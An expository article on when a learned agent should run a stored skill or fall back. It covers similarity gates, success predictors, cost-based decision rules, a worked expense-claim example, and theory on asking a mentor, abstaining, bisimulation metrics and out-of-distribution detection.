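# When a learned agent should use a skill it has acquired: similarity to past successes as a test

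## When to use a learned skill: the problem and the possible answers

A learned agent chooses its actions based on training or practice rather than rules that somebody wrote out in full. Examples include a robot controller trained by trial and error and a language model that operates a web browser. Many such agents can store a procedure they have found for doing a task and run it again. Whenever a task comes up that the procedure might fit, the agent has to choose whether to use it.

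A *skill* is a learned procedure that an agent can use instead of working out a task from scratch. It may be a trained policy (a mapping from situations to actions), a program, a text instruction or a stored plan. The *fallback* is what the agent does if it doesn't use the skill, such as making a new plan or asking a person for help. A *gate* is a rule for choosing between the skill and the fallback when the agent has to act.

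An office assistant has filed sixty expense claims for lunches and train tickets, all in the home currency. It has learned the skill of opening the form, copying the total from the receipt, picking a category and submitting the claim. If a hotel bill in Swiss francs arrives, the skill will run without any error message but claim the wrong amount. The slower fallback is to read the expenses policy, find the rule on exchange rates, fill in the form field by field and perhaps ask the employee. A crude gate could choose between the two by checking whether the currency symbol on the receipt has appeared before.

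### Four ways to decide

The simplest answer is *global certification*. Developers measure the skill's average result in training or in a test before release, and if it clears some bar, the agent uses the skill everywhere without checking each situation. For the expense assistant, that could mean running the skill on a few hundred old receipts and counting the correct claims. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning for robots, likewise require validation before newly trained model weights are deployed. Often nobody explicitly decides that a skill should be used everywhere. Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains agents by reward to build long behaviours out of shorter skills, and Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023), in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, observe that algorithms for discovering such skills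 usually assume that every skill applies everywhere.

A *similarity gate* allows the skill only if the present situation is close enough to recorded situations in which the skill succeeded. The Swiss hotel bill looks unlike the sixty earlier receipts, so the assistant falls back. Nobody needs to know why the skill worked on the earlier ones, which is a large part of the appeal. (Case-based reasoning, an older branch of AI, rests on much the same bet, that similar problems have similar solutions.)

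A *success predictor* is a model trained on past outcomes, failures included, that estimates the chance that the skill will succeed from the present state. The agent uses the skill when the estimate exceeds a threshold. Bagaria and colleagues write the rule, in slightly different symbols, as

$$I = \{\, s : P(\text{the skill reaches its goal} \mid \text{it starts in } s) > T \,\}$$

where $s$ is a state, $T$ is the threshold, and $I$ is the skill's initiation set, the reinforcement-learning term for the states from which a skill may start. Given enough failures to learn from, a predictor can pick up that the currency matters and the name of the restaurant doesn't. A similarity gate can't do this unless its measure of closeness already contains that distinction.

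*Written conditions* are explicit statements, stored with the skill, of when the agent may and may not use it, such as "home currency only". Bagaria and colleagues note that in planning, a human expert usually writes them. If the conditions are in plain English, another language model can check them. In *Skill-V* (2026), a model compares the task objective with each skill's declared scope and returns "applicable", "not applicable" or "uncertain". The model is instructed not to require that a skill's preconditions already hold, so "applicable" means that the skill could help at some point in the task, but not necessarily now.

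An agent can combine the last three approaches. Written conditions could rule out foreign receipts, a success predictor could score the rest, and a similarity check could flag receipts too different from past data for the predictor's estimate to be reliable. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) describes a different kind of hybrid, in which a language-model agent can invoke a skill as one of its actions, and training on preferences between runs influences when it does so.

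### Similarity as a number

A similarity gate needs a numerical measure of how close two inputs are, and modern systems usually get it from a neural network. The network represents each input, such as a receipt, a screenshot or a sentence, as a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Treating these lists as coordinates, a program can compute the distance between any two inputs. Training moves embeddings together or apart according to the network's objective. That objective might be to predict the next word or to match pictures with captions, but it is seldom to predict whether a given skill will work. A network may well put the Swiss hotel bill right next to a domestic one, because both are hotel bills.

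*Cosine similarity* is the most common way to compare two embeddings. It measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, although the second list is twice as long.

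The *nearest neighbour* of a new situation is the recorded situation most similar to it. The simplest similarity gate finds the nearest neighbour among the skill's past successes and allows the skill if the similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. Other versions use the five or ten nearest neighbours and weight each by its similarity. Raising the threshold makes the agent refuse more often, and some of the extra refusals will be mistakes.

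A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. For example, when the company opens an office in Zurich, foreign receipts go from rare to routine. Gao and colleagues give examples from robotics: a robot that recognises a new cup may still not know how to grip it, and one arm may be unable to make a movement that another can. The cup example is a particular problem for similarity gates, because a robot's vision system can correctly rate the new cup as similar to old ones even when the grip that worked on the old ones fails.

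### The decision rule

Whatever the gate looks like, the standard for judging it is the same. The agent should use the skill when the skill's expected cost in this state, failures included, is below that of the fallback. If the skill costs $c$ to run, a failure costs $F$ on top, the skill succeeds in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$ and the fallback costs $b(s)$, the rule is

$$c + (1 - p(s))\,F < b(s).$$

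If the fallback can fail too, the cost of its failures belongs in $b(s)$.

*Marginal utility* is the outcome with the skill minus the outcome without it, in the same state. If drawbacks count as negative outcomes, the rule is to use the skill where its expected marginal utility is positive. The idea is much older than language models. *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle* defines the utility of a set of stored action sequences as the search time they save.

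A gate can make two kinds of error. *False acceptance* is using a skill when the fallback has the better expected outcome, and *false refusal* is using the fallback when the skill does. If a skill succeeds 95% of the time in some state, a single failure there doesn't mean that using it was an error.

Success and marginal utility are easy to confuse, and a gate built on past successes invites exactly that confusion. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, ran a language model on the same tasks with and without a candidate skill in its prompt. Their store of evidence covers 240 task states:

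| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Correct both with and without the skill | 204 |
| Correct only with the skill | 23 |
| Correct only without the skill | 7 |
| Wrong both times | 6 |

A log that records only runs with the skill would show 227 successes in 240, or 94.6%, which would make the skill look very effective. But the model also got 204 of those 227 right without the skill. It got 23 states right only with the skill and 7 right only without it, so the skill's net contribution was 16 correct answers. Each state was run only once with the skill and once without, so chance will account for some of the 23 and some of the 7. Guo and colleagues summarize the point as "relevance is not applicability".

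Their own gate, SkillApt, keeps the similarity and changes what it looks up. It turns the words and adjacent word pairs of a question into 256 numbers by a fixed formula (no neural network is involved, so "similar" here just means similar wording) and finds the five nearest past questions for that skill. Each neighbour gets a value $y$: 1 if the skill turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it did the reverse and ½ if it made no difference to correctness. With cosine similarities $w$ as weights, and negative ones set to zero, the score is

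$$\frac{0.5 + \sum w\,y}{1 + \sum w}$$

and the agent loads the skill only if the score exceeds ½. Suppose the weights sum to 2. If the skill made no difference in any of the five neighbours, the score is exactly ½ and the agent does without it, however close the neighbours are. If one neighbour with weight 0.6 is a rescue, the score rises to 0.6 and the skill goes in. A gate that stored only successes with the skill could not tell these two cases apart.

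### A worked example

Some invented numbers for the expense assistant show how much time a gate can save. Running the skill uses 1 minute of somebody's time, and when it fails, someone needs 20 minutes to find and undo the wrong claim. The skill succeeds in 95% of familiar states and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 10% of states are unfamiliar. The fallback takes 5 minutes and always works.

The skill's expected cost is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 in a familiar state and 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13 in an unfamiliar one, compared with the threshold of 5. The break-even success rate is 80%. If the agent can tell the two kinds of state apart, it should use the skill only in familiar states.

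Now suppose the developers certify skills with an average success rate of at least 85%. This skill's average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, so it passes. Passing it is reasonable, because always using the skill takes an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 13 = 3.1 minutes per claim, against 5 for never using it. A perfect gate, which sends exactly the unfamiliar states to the fallback, reduces the average to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 minutes. A gate that sorts these two kinds of state can therefore save at most 0.8 of a minute per claim compared with always using the skill.

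Real gates make errors. If a gate catches 70% of unfamiliar states but wrongly refuses 20% of familiar ones, familiar states take 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 minutes on average and unfamiliar ones take 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 13 = 7.4. The overall average is 0.9 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 7.4 = 3.08 minutes, almost the same as the 3.1 minutes with no gate. If consulting the gate takes longer than about a second, the assistant is faster without it.

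The reason is that familiar states are nine times as common as unfamiliar ones. Each unfamiliar state the gate catches saves 8, and each familiar state it refuses wastes 3, so the saving per claim is 0.8 × (share of unfamiliar states caught) − 2.7 × (share of familiar states refused). Cutting false refusals from 20% to 5%, with the catch rate still at 70%, would bring the cost down to about 2.68, which is over half of the saving a perfect gate could achieve. Whether gating lowers the cost therefore depends on the gate's accuracy, and false refusals matter a lot when most states are familiar.

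It also depends on how many states are unfamiliar. Average cost per claim for three different mixes:

| Policy | 0% unfamiliar | 10% unfamiliar | 30% unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the skill | 2.0 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Never use it | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Perfect gate | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Gate with the errors above | 2.6 | 3.08 | 4.04 |

The discussion so far relies on the similarity gate's main assumption, that the unfamiliar states are the ones where the skill does badly. If the skill fails mostly on receipts that look ordinary, such as a lunch bill with a bottle of wine that the policy excludes, the gate may prevent few of its failures even if it measures familiarity without error.

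### The price of checking

Researchers recognised early that a stored procedure needs conditions for its use, and that checking those conditions takes effort. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended STRIPS, the planner for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, so that it replaced the particular boxes and doors in a finished plan with variables and stored the plan with a formula of conditions sufficient for it to work. The stored plans cut total time on one test problem from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds, but on another only from 7:03 to 6:34. STRIPS could not solve the last problem in the series without them. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson also warned that the conditions of a large plan might grow too long for the theorem prover to handle, and that a system that never forgot a plan risked "being swamped". Laird, Rosenbloom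 and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, described a similar way to save work in Soar, a general problem-solving architecture. When Soar lacks the knowledge to make a decision, it opens a subgoal to work it out, and "chunking" then adds a rule that replaces that work the next time. Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, argued for selective storage, with a program that kept only the plan fragments that it used often or that helped with hard subproblems. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, then reported that the rules a problem solver learns by analysing its own solutions may be of no use in practice, because testing whether they apply can take more time in total than applying them saves. This is called the *utility problem*. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning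 Engines* (2020) explains a version of it for stored action sequences, which usually take more arguments than basic actions do, so there are more ways to fill them in and the planner has more branches to search.

### For and against certification

The utility problem is the first argument for global certification. A certified skill needs no check when it is used, while a gate adds work to every task, including the many where the agent would have used the skill anyway. Two systems reduce this work without eliminating it. The planner in *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* tests its retrieval rules at only one point in the search instead of at every step, and *SkillBrowser* (2026) lets a language-model agent skip the search for skills when it needs no outside guidance.

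Certification also produces no false refusals, which the worked example shows can do a lot of harm. Training may also remove the problem. If the developers add foreign receipts to the training set and the skill learns to convert currencies, the example moves to the 0% column of the table, where using no gate does better than using the imperfect gate (2 versus 2.6, where lower is better). Anyone who expects training to keep getting broader has a decent reason to see gates as a stopgap.

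A gate that learns tends to keep refusing the states it has already refused. Bagaria and colleagues describe this as a "pessimistic bias" in skills that are still improving: once the agent has marked a state as unsuitable, it stops running the skill from there, so the skill gets no practice in that state and the agent gathers no evidence that the mark is out of date. The same should happen with a similarity gate whose list of successes grows only when the gate lets the skill run. Certification avoids this problem because the agent keeps running the skill everywhere, though it has to accept failures in some places to get that evidence.

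The argument against certification is that an average success rate doesn't show where a skill fails. A skill that succeeds 89.5% of the time in every state would get the same certificate as the expense skill, which has the same average but is good in nine states out of ten and hopeless in the tenth. Always using either skill costs 3.1. A gate can't reduce that cost for the first skill, but could reduce it by up to 0.8 for the second. Developers could break the test results down by type of receipt, but only for types they thought of in advance.

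*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a study of why skills succeed and fail, found that a skill often contains plausible guidance that the agent applies mechanically, applies after missing a condition, or carries into a situation where its assumptions no longer hold. In those runs, the skill's content may be good and the mistake may be the decision to follow it, which a developer does not test by certifying the content. The number of skills matters as well. Bagaria and colleagues argue that treating every skill as available everywhere does not scale, since each added skill widens the choice at every step and most skills are irrelevant in most states. On that view, a gate can be useful because it shortens the list of options, in addition to preventing failures.

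Distribution shift is probably the most serious objection, because it can make a correct certificate wrong without any change in the skill. The 89.5% success rate assumes that 10% of states are unfamiliar. Once the Zurich office opens and that share reaches 30%, average success drops to 78.5%, which is below the bar. Always using the skill then takes an average of 5.3 minutes per claim, which is worse than never using it, as is the case once the share passes about 27%. The mediocre gate, which was barely worth having at 10%, now saves more than a minute per claim.

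## What can be proved about acting on similarity to past cases

A similarity gate relies on the assumption that what worked in one situation will work about as well in a similar one. Writing that assumption as an inequality makes it possible to prove how much an agent can lose by relying on it. One of the most complete results is a theorem by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent follows its own policy in familiar states and asks a supervisor what to do in unfamiliar ones. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, and nobody resets it after a mistake.

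### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent sees a state at each step and picks an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. Most theory about learning in such processes assumes that the agent can recover from any error, so it can safely try everything. Plaut and colleagues drop this assumption and illustrate the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Either choice could leave it with low reward forever, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward.

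The agent can avoid this problem by asking a mentor, who at any step can show the action they would take in that state. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, because the theorem measures the agent against the mentor. *Regret* is the mentor's expected total reward over $T$ steps minus the agent's, when both start from the same state. The aim is for both regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question approach zero as $T$ grows.

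With infinitely many states, asking isn't enough on its own, since the agent may never meet the same state twice. It has to carry answers over to nearby states, and the assumption that allows this is *local generalization*:

$$\bigl|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in $s$, $\lVert s-s'\rVert$ is the distance between the two states, and $L$ is a constant. The left side compares taking the mentor's action for $s$ with taking the mentor's action for $s'$, both in state $s$. If $L$ is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, using the action for $s'$ lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. The full theorem also requires the same kind of inequality for the probabilities of the next state, so that using the action for $s'$ changes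 those probabilities only slightly.

This is an assumption about marginal utility. If the fallback is to ask the mentor, the inequality limits how much worse the borrowed action can be than the fallback in the same state, ignoring any loss from asking itself.

The distance can be measured in any encoding of the situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped just above 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place the two far apart.

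At each step, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state, and a default learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent takes the stored states in which the mentor chose that same action, and computes the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is no such state, the agent asks. It does what the mentor does and stores the state together with the mentor's action.
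4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

To train the default algorithm, the agent also asks at random, with probability $k/T$ at each step. It does this even in familiar states, where it still takes the action it had proposed.

This rule is a better gate than a plain nearest-neighbour check because it compares the new state only with states in which the mentor took the proposed action. Suppose the expense assistant proposes to copy the total from a Swiss hotel bill, and the nearest stored receipt is another Swiss bill, on which the mentor converted the currency. Under a plain check, the new bill would count as familiar and the assistant would copy the total. Under the rule above, the assistant ignores the other Swiss bill and checks whether the nearest receipt on which the mentor copied the total is too far away.

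### The bounds and the price of dimension

The agent acts on its own only within $\varepsilon$ of a state where the mentor took the same action, so by local generalization each mistake costs at most $L\varepsilon$. If the default algorithm proposes something other than the mentor's action $R$ times on average, the expected total loss is at most $L\varepsilon R$. The expected number of questions is at most a constant times

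$$k + R + \frac{|A|\;\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{diam}^n]}{\varepsilon^n}.$$

The $k$ questions are the random ones that train the default algorithm. $R$ appears because the agent stores each answer under the mentor's action, so after a wrong proposal it may have to ask again nearby the next time it makes the same one. In the last term, $|A|$ is the number of actions, $n$ is the dimension of the state (how many numbers describe it), and diam is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. The fraction is roughly the number of patches of size $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the visited region once for each action.

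A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes mistakes cheaper but leaves more patches to ask about. The choice $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ balances the two. The quantity $L\varepsilon R$ is the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run. Since a catastrophe can cost the reward of every remaining step, regret in reward can be about $T$ times as large. The final bounds are

$$\text{regret} \in O\Bigl(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\bigl(d\log T+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \text{questions} \in O\Bigl(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\bigl(d+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{diam}^n]\bigr)\Bigr),$$

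where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The number $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complicated the mentor's policy might be, and the agent must know the class of policies it comes from. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, describes how far the next state has to be spread out at random. A value near 0 allows an environment that picks almost any state it likes, and the bounds get worse accordingly.

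Both bounds contain the factor $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, and its exponent approaches 1 as the dimension rises. Ignoring constants and the factors in brackets, it works out as follows:

| Dimension $n$ | Exponent | Questions in 1,000,000 steps | Steps until the share of questions is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 534,000 | 10²² |
| 256 | 513/514 | about 973,000 | 10⁵¹⁴ |

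The last row sets the dimension to 256 because Guo and colleagues' SkillApt gate represents a question with 256 numbers. At that dimension the theorem is true but has no practical use, since the agent may ask at almost every step. These are worst-case figures for an agent that starts with no data, so a deployed agent might do far better. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded data would improve the bounds a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions. States described by 256 numbers may also vary in only a few independent ways, which the theorem does not take into account.

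A bigger gap is that the theorem assumes a distance oracle. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or see the encoding, but something has to give it the exact distance to the nearest relevant stored state, in an encoding for which local generalization holds. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. The theorem's guarantee therefore covers a gate built on embeddings only if local generalization holds for the embedding used, which is an empirical question.

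### Why the assumptions can't simply go

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) contains two impossibility results that show how much the guarantees depend on their assumptions. The agent has a mentor, and its only objective is survival. Its payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and the product of the payoffs is its chance of surviving the whole run.

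One result drops the assumption of local generalization but keeps the mentor's policy simple. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes action 1 in one short interval and action 0 everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's action causes a catastrophe. Suppose the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps, and the special interval is one of about 31,600 equal sections. About 30 inputs will land in that section, but the chance that the agent asks about any of them is about 3%. As the number of steps $T$ grows, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$ becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Being close to a known safe case doesn't help here, because the correct action can change at any point.

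The other result keeps the assumption of local generalization but allows the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. Again the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the range is split into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section doesn't help in the next. With $L = 1$, a wrong action lowers the probability of survival by at most 0.00005, and by 0.000025 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 of the sections. It will be wrong on about 450,000 steps, and its chance of surviving them all is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. The proof holds even if the agent knows $L$ and sees every input in advance.

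So a similarity gate needs a good distance measure, and the right action must also follow a pattern the agent can learn. Without such a pattern, the agent can't limit how many errors it makes, and even small errors add up if there are enough of them. The positive theorem relies on the similarity check to limit how much harm each mistake does and on the default algorithm to limit the number of mistakes.

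Plaut and colleagues also describe an algorithm for one-dimensional inputs that narrows the range an answer covers as the agent reuses it. The agent divides the line into short buckets, asks the mentor once in each and reuses the answer there. After using a bucket a set number of times, the agent splits it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. With a million steps and buckets of length 1/32,000, the split comes after about 32 uses. If the mentor's action is constant on each of $K$ stretches of the line, the agent's chance of survival falls short of the mentor's by at most about $0.002LK$. Most practical similarity gates instead treat a stored success as equally good evidence on its first reuse and its thousandth, although the total loss from a slightly wrong answer grows with every use.

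### Refusing when there is nobody to ask

Many agents have no mentor available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent that already has a policy for the task and at each step either runs it or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while running the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. This is very close to the choice between using a skill and using a safe fallback.

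In this setup, the most familiar input is at the origin, where running the policy is worthwhile, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The average rewards for running the policy on two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The agent sees a noisy reward only when it runs the policy, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

Some caution is necessary in this model. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, then for some reward functions, running the policy at the first step whatever the input gives infinite expected regret. But caution cannot always keep regret low. If every input lies at distance $T$, the policy might earn 1 or lose about $LT$, and the agent can find out which only by running it. One trial in the bad case adds about $LT$ to the regret, and never trying in the good case adds $T$ over the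 whole run, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$.

Between these extremes, the algorithm of Liaw and Plaut always abstains beyond a radius of $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million steps. It divides the region inside into small cubes and runs the policy in each cube until the average reward there, plus an allowance for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero. It then abstains in that cube permanently. So the algorithm acts by default in a familiar region, and one bad result doesn't make it stop. Abstaining permanently does no harm here because the policy never changes, but for a skill that is still improving, it would produce the pessimistic bias that Bagaria and colleagues describe.

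The expected regret is at most of the order of

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\cdot P(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. The term before the plus sign covers learning inside the trusted region. The rest is the loss from refusing every distant input, including those where the policy would have worked, so it bounds the loss from false refusals. It grows more slowly than $T$ for any fixed distribution of inputs.

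Ignoring constants, though, this guarantee is again weak. In one dimension and over a million steps, $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$ comes to about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, or 1 million in total. The guarantee beats always abstaining only after roughly 25 million steps. The algorithm must also be given $L$ and the noise level. The proof requires independent inputs from a distribution that doesn't drift, so the guarantee no longer applies if the Zurich office opens halfway through the run.

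### Distances that come with a guarantee

For some distances, one can prove that nearby states have similar values. The best known are *bisimulation metrics*, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) introduced in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Two states are close under such a metric if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to similar next states:

$$d(s,t) = \max_a \Bigl( |r(s,a)-r(t,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\bigl(P(s,a),P(t,a)\bigr) \Bigr)$$

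Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the distribution over next states, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount on future reward. $W_d$ measures the distance between two distributions as the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other, where moving an amount of probability $p$ from state $u$ to state $v$ counts as $p \cdot d(u,v)$. The definition is recursive because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors. Setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly leads to a unique solution.

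Let $V^*(s)$ be the best total reward, with discounting, that an agent can expect from state $s$. The metric then satisfies

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(t)| \le d(s,t).$$

With the same costs as before, the expense skill takes 1 minute on a domestic hotel bill and, if it always fails on Swiss ones, 21 minutes on a Swiss hotel bill. The fallback takes 5 minutes on either bill, and the task then ends. The difference between the bills is 20 for the skill and 0 for the fallback, so their bisimulation distance is 20. Unlike an embedding that groups hotel bills together, the bisimulation metric separates these two because the skill's cost differs between them. But the distance overstates the difference in the best available cost, which is only 4, since that cost is 1 minute on the domestic bill and 5 on the Swiss one.

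To decide whether to copy an action, the agent also needs a bound on what it could lose by doing so. Castro and Precup (2010) provide one in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*. They solve a small task, find the closest state $s$ in it for each state $t$ of a larger task, and take the action in $t$ that was best in $s$. If the agent acts optimally afterwards, this action loses at most $2d(s,t)$ compared with the best action in $t$. The factor of two arises because the best value in $t$ can exceed that in $s$ by up to $d(s,t)$, and the copied action can do worse in $t$ than in $s$ by up to the same amount. For the two hotel bills, copying the skill from the domestic bill loses 16 minutes, within the bound of 40.

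Plaut and colleagues derive the same factor of two in the same way. If each action's payoff changes by at most $L$ times the distance, and the mentor always takes the best action, then local generalization holds with the constant $2L$.

Castro and Precup describe the standard metric as pessimistic. The formula takes the maximum over all actions, so a difference in an action that no sensible agent would choose is enough to make two states count as far apart. A gate with this metric would block many good uses of a skill, so they proposed less pessimistic variants. They also found that transfer worked better when it included multi-step actions, which are skills in the sense used here, than when it used only single-step actions.

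Computing the metric requires the rewards and consequences of every action in both states. An agent with this information can directly compare what the skill and the fallback would do in the present state, so it doesn't need a similarity gate. The metric is more useful as a standard for judging distances that are easier to compute, or as a training target. Later researchers have trained networks to approximate it from experience, but the guarantee then depends on how good the approximation is.

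### Choosing by weighted cases

Economists reached a similar rule from a different direction. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler asked how people choose when they can't list the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. In their theory, a decision-maker remembers cases, each consisting of a problem $q$, the act $a$ chosen in it and the result $r$. Faced with a new problem $p$, they score each act by

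$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r)\,\in\,M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

and choose the act with the highest score. $M$ is the memory, $s(p,q)$ is the similarity of the two problems and $u(r)$ is the utility of the result. An act that nobody has tried scores 0, so zero works as an aspiration level: a result above it counts in favour of an act, and a result below it counts against.

Setting the aspiration level to the cost of the fallback turns this into a gate. For the expense assistant, let $u$ be the minutes saved compared with the 5-minute fallback, which makes it 4 for a success and −16 for a failure. A new receipt arrives with these cases in memory:

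| Past use of the skill | Similarity to the new receipt | Minutes saved | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic lunch | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Domestic train ticket | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Foreign hotel bill | 0.3 | −16 | −4.8 |

The total is −0.8, so the assistant falls back. A gate that stored only successes and had a threshold of 0.5 would have run the skill. Since the formula includes failures and their size, a less similar case can outweigh two closer ones.

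If the memory contains three more domestic lunches with similarity 0.5, the sum rises to 5.2 and the assistant runs the skill, although it has learned nothing new about foreign receipts. Gilboa and Schmeidler also consider dividing each weight by the total weight, but this doesn't help here because the resulting average would also be positive (about 1.9). A similarity function that gave domestic lunches a weight near zero for a foreign receipt would help, but the theory gives no method for finding one.

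Their main theorem is about consistency. If a person's preferences between acts, given different possible memories, satisfy certain axioms, then the person behaves as if maximizing the sum for some similarity function. That function is derived from the person's choices and need not match any observable resemblance between problems. The axioms also don't guarantee that the choices are good. This is a much weaker result than a regret bound, although the formula is closer to what a designer of a gate might build.

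### Is the most similar case the most useful one?

Case-based reasoning has relied on the same assumption in practice for longer. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning*, Atzeni, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2021) describe its usual cycle. A system retrieves a similar past problem, adapts its solution, checks whether the result works, and retains it if it does. Their agent for text-based games reuses a past action only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, and uses a neural network instead if it can't retrieve and adapt a valid action.

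In *Adaptation-guided retrieval* (1998), Barry Smyth and Mark Keane argued that the usual practice of retrieving the most similar case rests on an unwarranted assumption that this case will be the most useful. A case's usefulness depends on how easily the system can adapt the old solution to the new problem, and surface features may be a poor guide to that. Suppose the expense assistant receives a bill for a lunch in Zurich. By most measures the nearest case is a lunch at home, but the stored procedure for it has no step for exchange rates. A train ticket bought in euros looks less similar, yet its procedure needs only a different rate. Smyth and Keane proposed estimating during retrieval how much adaptation each case would need, using explicit knowledge of which changes the system can make.

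Their objection is stronger when an agent runs a skill unchanged. The agent then depends entirely on choosing well, because it can't repair a poor choice before acting the way a case-based system can.

In *When Experience Is Wrong* (1999), David Leake and David Wilson set out two conditions for reusing cases to be worthwhile. *Problem-solution regularity* means that similar problems have similar solutions, so an old solution is a good place to start. *Problem-distribution regularity* means that new problems resemble old ones often enough for the library to contain a similar case. The Swiss hotel bill violates problem-solution regularity if the system matches it to a domestic one. Opening the Zurich office violates problem-distribution regularity, even with a perfect measure of similarity, because the library has few foreign cases.

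A similarity gate can detect only one of these failures. If the library has nothing close to the present input, the similarity score will be low and the gate will block the skill. If close problems have different solutions, the score will still be high and the gate will let the skill run. Leake and Wilson point out that either kind of regularity can fade as users, tasks or the environment change. They recommend tracking a system's performance over time to notice when that happens, which a gate that looks only at the present input can't do.

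One way to restore problem-solution regularity is to train the similarity measure on the outcomes of reuse. Atzeni and colleagues use a training objective meant to give similar representations to contexts in which reusing an action earned a reward. This makes the similarity gate more like a predictor of success, and the training requires records of both successful and failed reuse.

### Can an agent tell that an input is unfamiliar?

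The results about asking and abstaining assume that the agent can tell how unfamiliar its situation is. Separate theoretical work examines whether it can learn to do so from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalized the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. A learner sees samples from one distribution, the familiar inputs. In use, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from a second distribution that it has never seen, and the learner must identify which distribution each input came from. The paper proves that this is impossible under several sets of assumptions. Overlap is the most obvious obstacle, because no learner can sort the inputs without error if both distributions produce the same ones.

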